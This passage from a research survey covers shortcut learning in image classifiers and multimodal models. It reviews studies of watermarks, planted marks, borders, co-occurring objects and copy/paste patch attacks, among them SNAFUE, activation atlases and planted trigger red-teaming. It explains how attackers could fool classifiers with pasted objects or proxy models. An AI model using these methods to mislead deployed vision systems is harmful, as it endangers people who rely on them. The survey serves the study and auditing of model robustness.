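The other scripts serve as control edits, since they cover about as much of the picture. Chinese characters had a clearly stronger effect than the other scripts. The classes that reacted most to the other scripts naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Those that reacted to Chinese characters included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which are not defined by text. The characters were random, so their meaning cannot explain the effect, though meaning might explain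 the effect of readable watermarks such as the word "church" in *SwordBench* (2026).

In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the characters, so adding the watermark can raise the scores of many classes besides "carton". It lowered the scores of some others. Bykov and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Zhiheng Li's team in which a transparent Chinese watermark lowered performance on ImageNet's validation photographs by 10.6% on average. That figure counts all wrong answers, not only "carton".

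### Marks that researchers planted

With tags, ink and watermarks, researchers have to work out afterwards what the training data contained. If they add a mark to the training data themselves, they know what the shortcut is and can control how often it appears.

Bacha and George did this with dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. They put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures and trained a small network from scratch, repeating this for 17 shares of marked dogs from 0% to 100%. They then tested each network on ships with the square and on dogs without it.

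As more of the training dogs had the square, the network misclassified more ships with the square and more dogs without it. It soon labelled ships with the square "dog", but it could still recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had it. The network trained with no marked dogs is the control, because any errors it makes on ships with the square must come from covering the corner or from ordinary mistakes.

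Simple probabilities help to explain why the ships failed first. Let p be the share of training dogs with the square, and suppose that the three classes are equally large. Only dogs have the square, so P(dog | square) is 1 for any p above zero. For a picture without the square,

P(dog | no square) = (1 − p) / (3 − p).

| Training dogs with the square | P(dog \| square) | P(dog \| no square) |
|---|---|---|
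| 5% | 100% | 32% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 85% | 100% | 7% |
| 95% | 100% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The square is a perfect sign of a dog even when only 5% of the dogs have it, but the network then has few examples to learn this from, and learning it reduces the loss only a little. When more dogs have the square, the network relies on it more, so adding it to ships changes more of their predicted labels. The absence of the square becomes strong evidence against "dog" only when p is high. At lower p, many of the training dogs have no square, so the network also has to learn what dogs look like.

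Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, marked both classes in a two-class task. Their mark was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, on 30% of the training pictures in each. They trained networks on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and tested each network on three versions of the test pictures:

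- congruent, in which every picture had its own class's line
- incongruent, in which every picture had the other class's line
- neutral, in which no picture had a line

Accuracy was very high on the congruent pictures and low on the incongruent ones. The congruent pictures are a good control, since a red line hides as many pixels as a blue one. Three pixels are about 0.3% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so an attacker would need to change very few pixels.

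The networks had also learned real features of the classes, because they still did well on the neutral pictures. Those features did not prevent errors when the wrong line appeared. Lines were equally common in both classes, so a missing line gave no information about the label, and removing one would have done much less harm than swapping it.

In a second version, Dagaev and colleagues replaced the lines with a faint, fixed pattern of random noise for each class and found the same overall result. People can barely see the pattern, as with a gradient attack, but the attacker only has to copy it from one class to the other.

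A mark can become a shortcut without being common. It was on 30% of each class here and on about 20% of the horses in Pascal VOC, though these figures come from different models and tasks and do not give a general threshold. How reliably the mark predicts the label also matters. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) marks chest X-rays with symbols that are sometimes wrong. Each of five labels has its own symbol, which appears on 81% of the training X-rays with that label and 9% of those without it. In one test set, each symbol appears only on X-rays without its label, so adding it is a shortcut edit.

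The mark can also come from the camera. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle from the printed code on its underside. When each phone had photographed both manufacturers' bottles equally often, a ResNet34 scored 97.4%. The team then trained it on iPhone and Samsung photographs of one manufacturer's bottles and Huawei and Redmi photographs of the other's. Its accuracy on a balanced test set fell to 50.5%, about chance. It assigned every iPhone and Samsung photograph to the first manufacturer, whoever had made the bottle, so someone could control the network's answer through their choice of phone.

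Jackson and colleagues also ran a gradient attack on both versions of the network. The attack on the version trained on balanced data mostly changed pixels around the printed code and other visible features of the bottle. The attack on the other version produced pink and green bands in the flat, empty areas, whichever photograph they started from. This second attack seems to have exploited traces of the camera, the same shortcut a person could use by switching phones.

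### Borders, and the difference between removing and inserting

Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network did not rely on the horse tag, but it learned a shortcut for aeroplanes that came from image software. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands of sky, which the network learned to use. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, so padding can have an effect through its pattern as well as by making an object look farther away.

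In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) found a border shortcut in a simulated quantum classifier that sorted small colour pictures from Caltech-101 into ten classes, including leopards, hawksbill turtles and motorbikes. The leopard pictures had a dark top row of pixels, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 in the top rows of the other classes. In maps of the classifier's evidence, a median of 89% of the net evidence for "leopard" was in a border two pixels wide, which covers 23% of the picture.

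When Tongloy and Jomtarak filled this border with each picture's average colour, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, or 3 of 30 pictures. Accuracy over all ten classes fell from 62% to 47%, or about 45 more errors in 300 pictures. Leopards can account for at most 27 of these, so the change also made the classifier worse at recognising other classes. Tongloy and Jomtarak later trimmed 4% off every side of the pictures and retrained the classifier, this time with random crops. The border's share of the leopard evidence then fell to 17%.

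The blanking test shows that the classifier needed the border to recognise most leopards, but not that a dark border would make it label a turtle "leopard". The table compares three invented rules that a classifier might follow.

| Rule for answering "leopard" | Leopard with its border blanked | Turtle with a dark border added |
|---|---|---|
| The dark border is enough | Not "leopard" | "Leopard" |
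| Both the border and a leopard's body are necessary | Not "leopard" | Not "leopard" |
| Either the border or a leopard's body is enough | "Leopard" | "Leopard" |

The result fits the first two rules, but an attacker could use the border on a turtle only if the first is correct. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to copy the dark row onto the turtle pictures and count the new "leopard" answers. Adding a bright row to the same pictures would be a suitable control.

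The mathematics of this classifier gives a specific reason for caution. Its score for a class depends on products of pairs of pixel values. Apart from some rescaling, the score for a picture with border B and interior I is

q(B) + q(I) + 2m(B, I),

where q is the contribution of each part alone and m is the contribution of the two together. Blanking a leopard's border removes q(B) + 2m(B, I). Adding the same border to a turtle with interior J contributes q(B) + 2m(B, J). If most of the effect on leopards comes from m(B, I), the border may do little for a turtle, or even lower its "leopard" score.

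A removal test can also miss a shortcut that works well for an attacker. In Bacha and George's experiment, when a moderate share of the training images of dogs had the square, the network still recognised dogs without it. Someone who tested only images of dogs without the square would have concluded that it hardly mattered, even though adding it to images of ships already made the network label them as dogs.

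## Backgrounds and objects that usually accompany a class

Some spurious features are part of the scene, unlike a copyright mark or a dark border. Firefighters tend to appear with fire trucks, and feeders with hummingbirds. Adding a firefighter or a feeder to a picture of something else is easy, but the picture then shows two things, and sometimes a label for either would be defensible.

### A deer's head on a spider's web

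Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, looked for ImageNet classes that the network VGG-11 recognises by their surroundings. They ran an object detector on about 50 photographs of each class to draw boxes around the objects, and made a Grad-CAM heatmap of the network's answer. They then computed

ratio = sum of heatmap values inside the box / sum over the whole image,

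taking the highest ratio if there were several boxes. The average was 96.73% for the Japanese spaniel and 11.08% for the black and gold garden spider. The detector found the spider well enough, but the heatmap was brightest on the web.

A class can have a low ratio even when the model has not learned a shortcut. Valleys scored 7.75% and seashores 2.46% because they contain no object to put in a box, and the detector could not recognize some objects, such as bell cotes. Szandała and Maciejewski therefore inspected the lowest-scoring classes by hand, and the spider class stood out.

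They then merged a picture of a deer's head with a picture of a web. VGG-11 had labelled the deer "hartebeest" and the web "spider web", and they counted both labels as correct. It labelled the merged picture "black and gold garden spider". Merging the pictures required no gradients, although Grad-CAM does use them.

The new label is clearly wrong, since the picture contains no spider. But this is a single example without a control edit, so it is weak evidence, like the horse tag pasted beside a car. The network might have given the same answer for a deer's head on any pattern of thin lines. Putting the head on a wire fence, and other animals on the web, would test this. The network labeled the web alone "spider web", so it seems to have learned to expect a garden spider when there is some object on a web.

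### Bird feeders and neural PCA

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to a network's internal activations.

The last layer of a network computes the logit for class k by multiplying each output of the layer before it by a weight and adding up the products. Neuhaus and colleagues collected these products for every training picture of the class and applied PCA to them. The logit can then be written as

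f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one direction. A direction often corresponds to a subgroup of the training pictures. For hummingbirds, one direction picked out pictures with a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training pictures. Another 15% show part of one.

To see what a direction responds to, the team started with a plain grey image and altered it, within a fixed limit, to make the direction's α as large as possible. An ordinary network would produce meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist gradient attacks. For the feeder direction, the resulting image showed a feeder and no hummingbird. A person then spent about 13 hours examining ten directions per class, together with the training pictures that activated each one most and their heatmaps. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious features in 233 classes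 remained.

The team also found real photographs that contained the feature without the class. Four networks labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Three of these networks were not used in the search, which suggests that the mistakes come from the training pictures the networks shared. The team chose the photographs because all four networks mislabelled them, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

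This work produced Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the class object. Networks are scored by the area under the curve, which measures how reliably they rank test pictures of the class above these photographs. A network that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

The average was 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders have their own class. The network used for the search scored 0.630. Removing the positive contributions of the spurious directions from its logits raised this to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points, so those directions accounted for much of the effect.

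The score is useful for comparing networks, but it is not an error rate. A photograph entered the set only if at least two of the four networks misclassified it. A network could also label every feeder "hummingbird" and still score 1, as long as it gave real hummingbirds higher confidence.

### Features that suffice alone and features that override an object

A feature suffices alone if a picture that contains it but no object of the target class still gets the target label. A feature overrides an object if adding it to a correctly classified picture of that object changes the label to the target class. Only overriding is fully a shortcut edit. A picture of an empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" is closer to a fooling image, because no ImageNet label is correct for it.

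Neuhaus and colleagues also found photographs of bees on feeders that the networks labelled "hummingbird", although the bees were in plain view and "bee" is an ImageNet class. The feeder influenced the label more than the bee did. But because these were found photographs, nobody knows whether the networks would have recognised the same bees without the feeder.

Whether a feature can produce a label by itself and whether it can override another object are separate questions. Suppose a feeder adds 4 to the logit for "hummingbird" and no other label scores above 1 in an empty garden. The feeder is then enough to produce the label by itself, but it does not override a clearly visible bee that gives "bee" a logit of 6. The spider's web, in contrast, overrode the deer's head but did not produce the spider label by itself. An attacker therefore has to test a feature with the other object in the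 picture.

### Reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a large scale. Their method, BEE, builds on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog".

1. Add a final layer to CLIP with one weight vector per class, and set each vector to CLIP's vector for the class name.
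2. Train this layer on ImageNet. Each weight vector drifts from the class name towards whatever helps to predict the class.
3. Have a program write captions for the training pictures, extract phrases from them, and discard any phrase related to a class.
4. Score each remaining phrase c for each class k, and keep the highest-scoring phrases.

With w_k for the trained weights of class k and M(c) for CLIP's vector for the phrase, the score is

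w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′ · M(c).

The score is high when a phrase fits class k much better than the class it matches least. For "fire truck", one such phrase was "firemen". The method does not need a misclassified photograph, which helps because ImageNet's test pictures are unlikely to include a peafowl among firefighters.

To test the phrases, Păduraru and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the animal with the added feature. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions. The table shows the results for CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.

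| Animal | Correct, animal alone | Added feature | Correct, with the feature | Labelled as the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | Firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% ("fire truck") |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | A man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% ("crossword") |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | Shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% ("American lobster") |

The classifier never gave the target label to a picture of an animal alone. When it misclassified the peafowl, it nearly always chose the target label. It gave 52% of the Bernese mountain dog pictures some other wrong label, so the link between shrimp and lobsters explains only some of the errors.

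The team showed the peafowl and Bernese pictures to other ImageNet models as well. The table gives the share that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Peafowl alone | With firemen | Bernese alone | With shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 100.0% | 13.8% | 91.2% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| VGG-19 | 100.0% | 35.9% | 83.1% | 46.2% |
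| EfficientNet-B1 | 100.0% | 42.6% | 88.1% | 67.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 100.0% | 60.6% | 95.7% | 63.9% |
| RegNet-X-32GF | 100.0% | 66.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 100.0% | 66.6% | 84.7% | 61.2% |
| Swin-B | 100.0% | 81.5% | 95.2% | 72.6% |

The pictures of animals alone show that the generator's style was not the problem, but they don't control for crowding. The generator drew a new picture for each description, so the peafowl may be smaller or partly hidden when firemen stand next to it. Replacing the firemen with cooks would be a better control. CLIP's usual mistake was "fire truck", which crowding alone would not explain. Crowding could still explain the accuracies in the second table, because they don't show which wrong labels the models chose.

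### When the picture contains two things

If someone adds a plate to a picture of a dog, a model that answers "plate" is not wrong. BEE largely avoids this problem by discarding phrases related to any class. ImageNet has no class for firefighters, so "peafowl" is still the only correct label for a picture of a peafowl with a firefighter added, and "fire truck" is wrong. The pasta is a less clear-cut example because ImageNet has a class for carbonara.

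Extra objects can also harm recognition when they aren't learned shortcuts. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), a program altered pictures one step at a time by adding an object or changing the main object's appearance or the setting. Classifiers became less accurate with each step.

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, deal with both problems. They test whether a model finds each object in a picture, so a second object is not a competing answer, and they compare usual companions with unusual ones. For two classes a and b, they measure how usual the pair is by

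log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)),

where p is the share of training pictures that contain the class or the pair. The value is positive for a toaster and a microwave, which appear together more often than chance, and low for a toaster and a car. On photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, models from several families scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when an object had unusual companions.

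The team also generated scenes and controlled the number of accompanying objects in each. They scored a fine-tuned DINOv3 network by F1, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

| Companions in the scene | F1, usual setting or companions | F1, unusual setting or companions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

Adding four objects that usually accompany the main object lowered the network's accuracy by less than 3 points, while adding four unusual companions lowered it by 44. Crowding therefore accounts for little of the loss. In an early version of these scenes, people named the main object in 98.3% of pictures when it was alone and 97.3% when it was among objects that never accompany it in COCO. The network's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0% between the same two conditions. People could still recognize the object, which a shortcut edit requires. The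 study measured how well models find the objects present, but did not test whether adding a chosen companion produces a chosen wrong label.

### Yes-or-no questions and SpurLens

Researchers can ask a multimodal language model about one object at a time, for example "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" The correct answer depends only on whether the picture contains a hydrant. If it doesn't, and a street scene changes the model's answer to "yes", the scene has caused an error.

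*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such cues. For each object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, such as a road for a hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they contain each suggestion. The team asks the model three versions of the yes-or-no question about the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and keeps the cue with the largest difference between the two groups. They do this separately for photographs with and without the object. The table gives their results on COCO, averaged over the classes.

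| Model | Finds the object, with cue | Finds the object, without cue | Reports an absent object, with cue | Reports an absent object, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, released in 2026, seldom reported absent COCO objects. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, it reported absent objects 18.8% of the time with the cue and 1.9% without it. Its rate with the cue was the highest of the five models. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues had found a similar link between feeders and hummingbirds.

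These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical cue, because SpurLens keeps the strongest one for each class. SpurLens also compares different photographs, which may differ in more than the cue.

Hosseini and colleagues next removed the parts of each picture that showed the object. On a set of ImageNet classes with strong cues, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of pictures with the cue and 37.2% of those without it. The high rate without the cue may come partly from the gap left behind, since masking an object can preserve its shape, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt as a warning helped only a little. Qwen2-VL's false reports with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also recognised fewer of the objects that appeared without their cue.

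### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from errors instead of suspected cues. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. The team asked it which of these errors a spurious feature might explain, and people accepted 194 of its suggestions. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is visible.

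For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The team kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 cases, about a third of which involve objects that usually appear together. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 15 models the team tested. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

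| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |

GPT-4o scores low on the original pictures because the team chose questions it had got wrong. The ordinary questions are a different set, so the gap between the last two columns reflects both the effect of the feature and the difficulty of the cases.

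Some cases also pass the 30-point rule by chance. With ten pictures of each kind, a difference of three pictures is enough. A model that was right half the time on both kinds would show such a difference by luck in 13% of cases. With three such independent models, at least one would do so in about a third of cases. Testing the 124 cases again on newly generated pictures, with and without the feature, would show how many still pass.

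### Editing one photograph, and results for newer models

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited photographs to replace one object with an unlikely one, then asked models about an absent object that often accompanies the original. For instance, if they replaced a fork, they might ask about a knife that was never there. Kimi-VL wrongly reported the absent object in 24.8% of the original photographs and 14.6% of the edited ones. InternVL2.5 improved by 7 points, but the other seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, improved by less than 3.

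These effects are much smaller than those in SpurLens. Xu and colleagues did not select the strongest cue for each class, and the unedited parts of the scene could still suggest the missing object. The edits may also leave visible flaws, although the team discarded poor results by hand.

Newer models still make mistakes when an object's presence or absence is unusual for the scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports that models are accurate when asked about a random absent object, but less so when the object usually accompanies things in the picture. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept the same 50 pictures and correct yes-or-no answers, but changed the questions to ask about present objects that clashed with the scene or absent ones that suited it. GPT-5, for example, missed a train in an office. Its F1 fell from 100 to 60.8, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 98.0 to 58.3.

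The team attributes the drop to context because the pictures did not change. But the questions were about different objects, and some may be smaller or harder to see. Pasting the same train, at the same size, into an office and a railway station would separate the two explanations.

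## Natural image patches found by studying the model

In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes a picture of a natural object into another picture, and the classifier gives an unexpected label. For example, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale can make a classifier label the whale a great white shark. Researchers found this combination by examining the inside of a network. Someone looking through ImageNet's photographs of hummingbirds would soon notice the feeders, but a similar search would not reveal the baseball's effect, because baseballs seldom appear with either animal.

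### Baseballs, air tanks and noodles

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied GoogLeNet with a kind of map they call an activation atlas. A network's activations at one position in a picture are a list of numbers that reflect which patterns the network has detected there.

1. Run a million ImageNet pictures through the network and record one layer's activations at a random position in each.
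2. Arrange these lists on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, and divide the map into cells.
3. Average the activations in each cell, and use optimisation to generate a picture that produces roughly that average. The picture gives people an idea of what the cell stands for.
4. Estimate how much the activations h in each cell add to the logit of class k, using h · ∇ₕ logit_k.

To compare two classes, the team sorted the cells by which class they favoured. One cell that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic, and also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks, so the team pasted a similar-looking object into a photograph of a snorkel.

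The baseball patch came from comparing the labels "grey whale" and "great white shark". One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". A larger one changed it to "baseball", which is reasonable because the image does contain a baseball.

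Noodles appeared among the cells that favoured "wok" over "frying pan". Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

The researchers tested only one network. For each pair of classes, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The network's classification changed to the target class for about two in five photographs, or one in two with the best size and corner for each. They used squares of random noise as a control. They chose these pairs because the atlas suggested a patch, and they warn that many other comparisons between classes suggest none.

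In a blog post about the work, Carter (2019) calls the baseball confusion a shortcut. By this report's definition it probably isn't one, because a picture containing a baseball is no more likely than others to show a shark. One of the network's detectors merely responds similarly to baseballs and sharks. The noodles probably are a shortcut, since they seem to accompany woks in the training data. An attacker can exploit either, but counting which things appear together in the training photographs would reveal only the link between noodles and woks.

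### Synthetic patches that suggest a natural object

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for such objects by first making an artificial patch that fools the network. They used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from lists of numbers, and adjusted its internal values by an amount δ to minimise

average over x, t and l of [−log p(c* | A(x, δ, t, l)) + R].

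Here A pastes the generated patch into photograph x at position l, after a random change t such as blurring or rotation. The classifier's probability for the target class is p, and R penalises fine-grained noise. The minimisation backpropagates gradients through the classifier and the generator, so it requires white-box access (access to the model's weights).

The photograph and position keep changing, so the patch has to work almost anywhere on any picture of the original class. Patches from the generator often contain shapes a person can name, unlike patterns made by optimising the pixels directly.

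The patches that made a ResNet50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles. The team guessed that a traffic light might work too, and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network had labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence, but labelled the altered one "fly" with 97%. Adding a blue object could also make the network label an Indian elephant as an "African elephant".

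These examples show that such combinations exist, but not how common they are. The team tried up to ten natural patches for nearly every attack, and showed the six of 50 photographs where pasting the patch most increased the model's confidence in the target class. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

They also generated pictures that maximised the score for "fly" alone, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. The circles seem to count towards "fly" mainly when the picture already contains a bee. A method that looks only for features of the target class could miss the circles.

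### SNAFUE

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced the human guess with an automatic search called SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"). The method takes an original class and a target class as input and has four steps.

1. Make 30 synthetic patches with a generator, as in the 2021 work, and keep the ten most effective.
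2. Run the synthetic patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the classifier, and record the activations just before its final layer.
3. Keep the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Leave out pictures for which the classifier ranks the target class among its ten likeliest answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target class.

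Similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors u and v, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each pasted picture covers about 15% of the photograph.

The success rate of a patch is

share of patched photographs labelled c* − share of unpatched photographs labelled c*.

If a classifier labels 4 of 50 photographs of envelopes "carton" before the patch is pasted in and 30 afterwards, the success rate is 60% − 8% = 52%. The subtraction removes the errors that the classifier made without the patch. Unlike the attack success rate defined earlier, this measure includes photographs that the classifier had already given some other wrong label.

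Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks. Three came from the activation atlas, three from the 2021 work and three from a 2022 study by Evan Hernandez's team. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes, and the patches usually showed objects like those in the original attacks.

They then ran two larger searches on a ResNet18. In one, they paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most confused it with. In the other, they tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects, to test how a vehicle might fail to detect a pedestrian.

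| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which a patch fooled the network on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The criterion in the last row is easy to meet, because each pair had 500 chances (ten patches on each of 50 photographs). The 6.9% is more informative but somewhat inflated, because the team used the same 50 photographs to choose the patches and to measure their success.

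For comparison, the team cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them the same way. A success rate of 50% was reached by 10.4% of these patches, so pasting in part of the target object was only moderately more effective than pasting in the patches SNAFUE selected. But this comparison does not show how well unrelated pictures would work. The classes were easy to confuse, so covering 15% of the photograph might sometimes be enough to change the label. Screening 300 randomly chosen pictures for each pair would show how much the matching in step 3 contributes.

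The 3,451 patches also include some unsurprising ones. For example, SNAFUE got the model to classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter because they belong to a different class. In other cases, the patches it found shared several features, such as brown animals, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which features mattered.

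The clearer findings, like the noodles and the baseball, fall into two groups. Casper and colleagues attribute some to biases in the training data. For example, cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children make it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Others seem to arise because the network represents two things similarly, such as black-and-white birds and killer whales, or red cars and fiddler crabs.

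For clothing and traffic, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, while the natural pictures chosen to match them almost never did. The closest natural matches must therefore lack much of what makes the synthetic patches effective. The experiment cannot show whether SNAFUE overlooks better pictures or whether no natural picture works well for such different classes.

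### Gradients in discovery but not in insertion

Anyone can paste a cat onto an envelope with an image editor, without using gradients. But in SNAFUE, cats were identified as effective by using gradients to optimise synthetic patches, and by comparing activations that only someone with the model's weights can record. The activation atlas also used gradients, both to generate its pictures and to estimate how much each cell contributes to a class. A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, could reuse a published combination but could not repeat the search on the same model.

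The guidance from synthetic patches is also hard for people to interpret. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50, for instance by relabelling training pictures that contained a fork as "cicada". They then made pictures with nine tools and asked 100 people per tool to pick each trigger from eight options. SNAFUE and the generator-made patches were among the best tools, but on average people chose correctly no more than half the time with any tool, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Networks usually learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural shortcuts may be harder to identify.

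SNAFUE reduces this problem by testing natural pictures directly. A person only has to say afterwards what the successful ones have in common.

### Patches from a proxy model

An attacker without access to a model's weights can study a different model trained on the same data. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) treated a ResNet-50 that sorted street scenes into "car" and "no car" as a black box, and trained a proxy, a BagNet, on the same data. A BagNet scores each small square of a picture separately and averages the scores, so its decision can be traced to particular squares in a single forward pass, without gradients.

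The scenes came from A2D2, a driving dataset in which people have labelled every pixel. The team looked for 17-by-17-pixel squares that scored in BagNet's top 1% for "car" but contained no part of a car. Many showed vegetation, buildings or rubbish bins, and edges were common. The team copied each square to 198 positions in its original picture, one at a time, and ran the ResNet-50 on each resulting picture.

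The share of "no car" pictures that the ResNet-50 labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%. BagNet's own errors rose from 37% to 65%. The patches thus transferred to the ResNet-50, but with a smaller effect. The table compares the patches with three controls on the ResNet-50.

| Pasted square | Average number of successful positions, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Patch chosen with BagNet | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
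| Chosen patch, filled with its average colour | 8.0 |
| Chosen patch, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

The shuffled and single-colour patches show that sharp edges cause some of the errors. Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from what the patches depict. However, random patches succeeded at more than half as many positions as the chosen ones, so choosing patches with BagNet accounts for only about 9 of the 20.6 successful positions. Some random patches may also contain shortcuts, in which case this figure underestimates the effect of shortcuts in general.

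Position mattered as well. Patches had almost no effect above street level and worked best at the lower left, where oncoming cars usually appear.

The method requires the target model's training data and a label for every pixel, which is used to rule out squares that contain cars. Few outside attackers would have both. The team intended the method for auditors, who may have the data but not the weights.

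### Scenes drawn from the words in CLIP's neurons

The method in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), by contrast, needs the model's weights but no gradients. Like BEE, it builds on CLIP's shared space for pictures and text, but it analyzes individual neurons, the units inside the network.

They found that a neuron's effect on CLIP's image vector, as passed on by later layers, nearly always lies along one direction r_n. They approximated this direction as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for common English words. Many neurons mix unrelated things. One had both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a kind of car, among its main words. An attacker can use a neuron like this to push a picture towards one class by adding something associated with another.

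To make CLIP mistake class y for class c*, they let v be CLIP's vector for the name of c* minus its vector for the name of y. They chose the 100 neurons whose directions were most closely aligned with v, either positively or negatively, and scored each word j by

w_j = Σ_n γ_{n,j} (v · r_n),

where γ_{n,j} is the weight of word j in neuron n. A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that favour c*. After removing synonyms of c*, they gave the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model LLaMA3. It wrote descriptions of scenes that combined some of these words with an object of class y, and an image generator drew the scenes. The team removed pictures by hand if they showed an object of class c* or lacked one of class y.

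The table shows how many of 100 generated pictures fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three runs.

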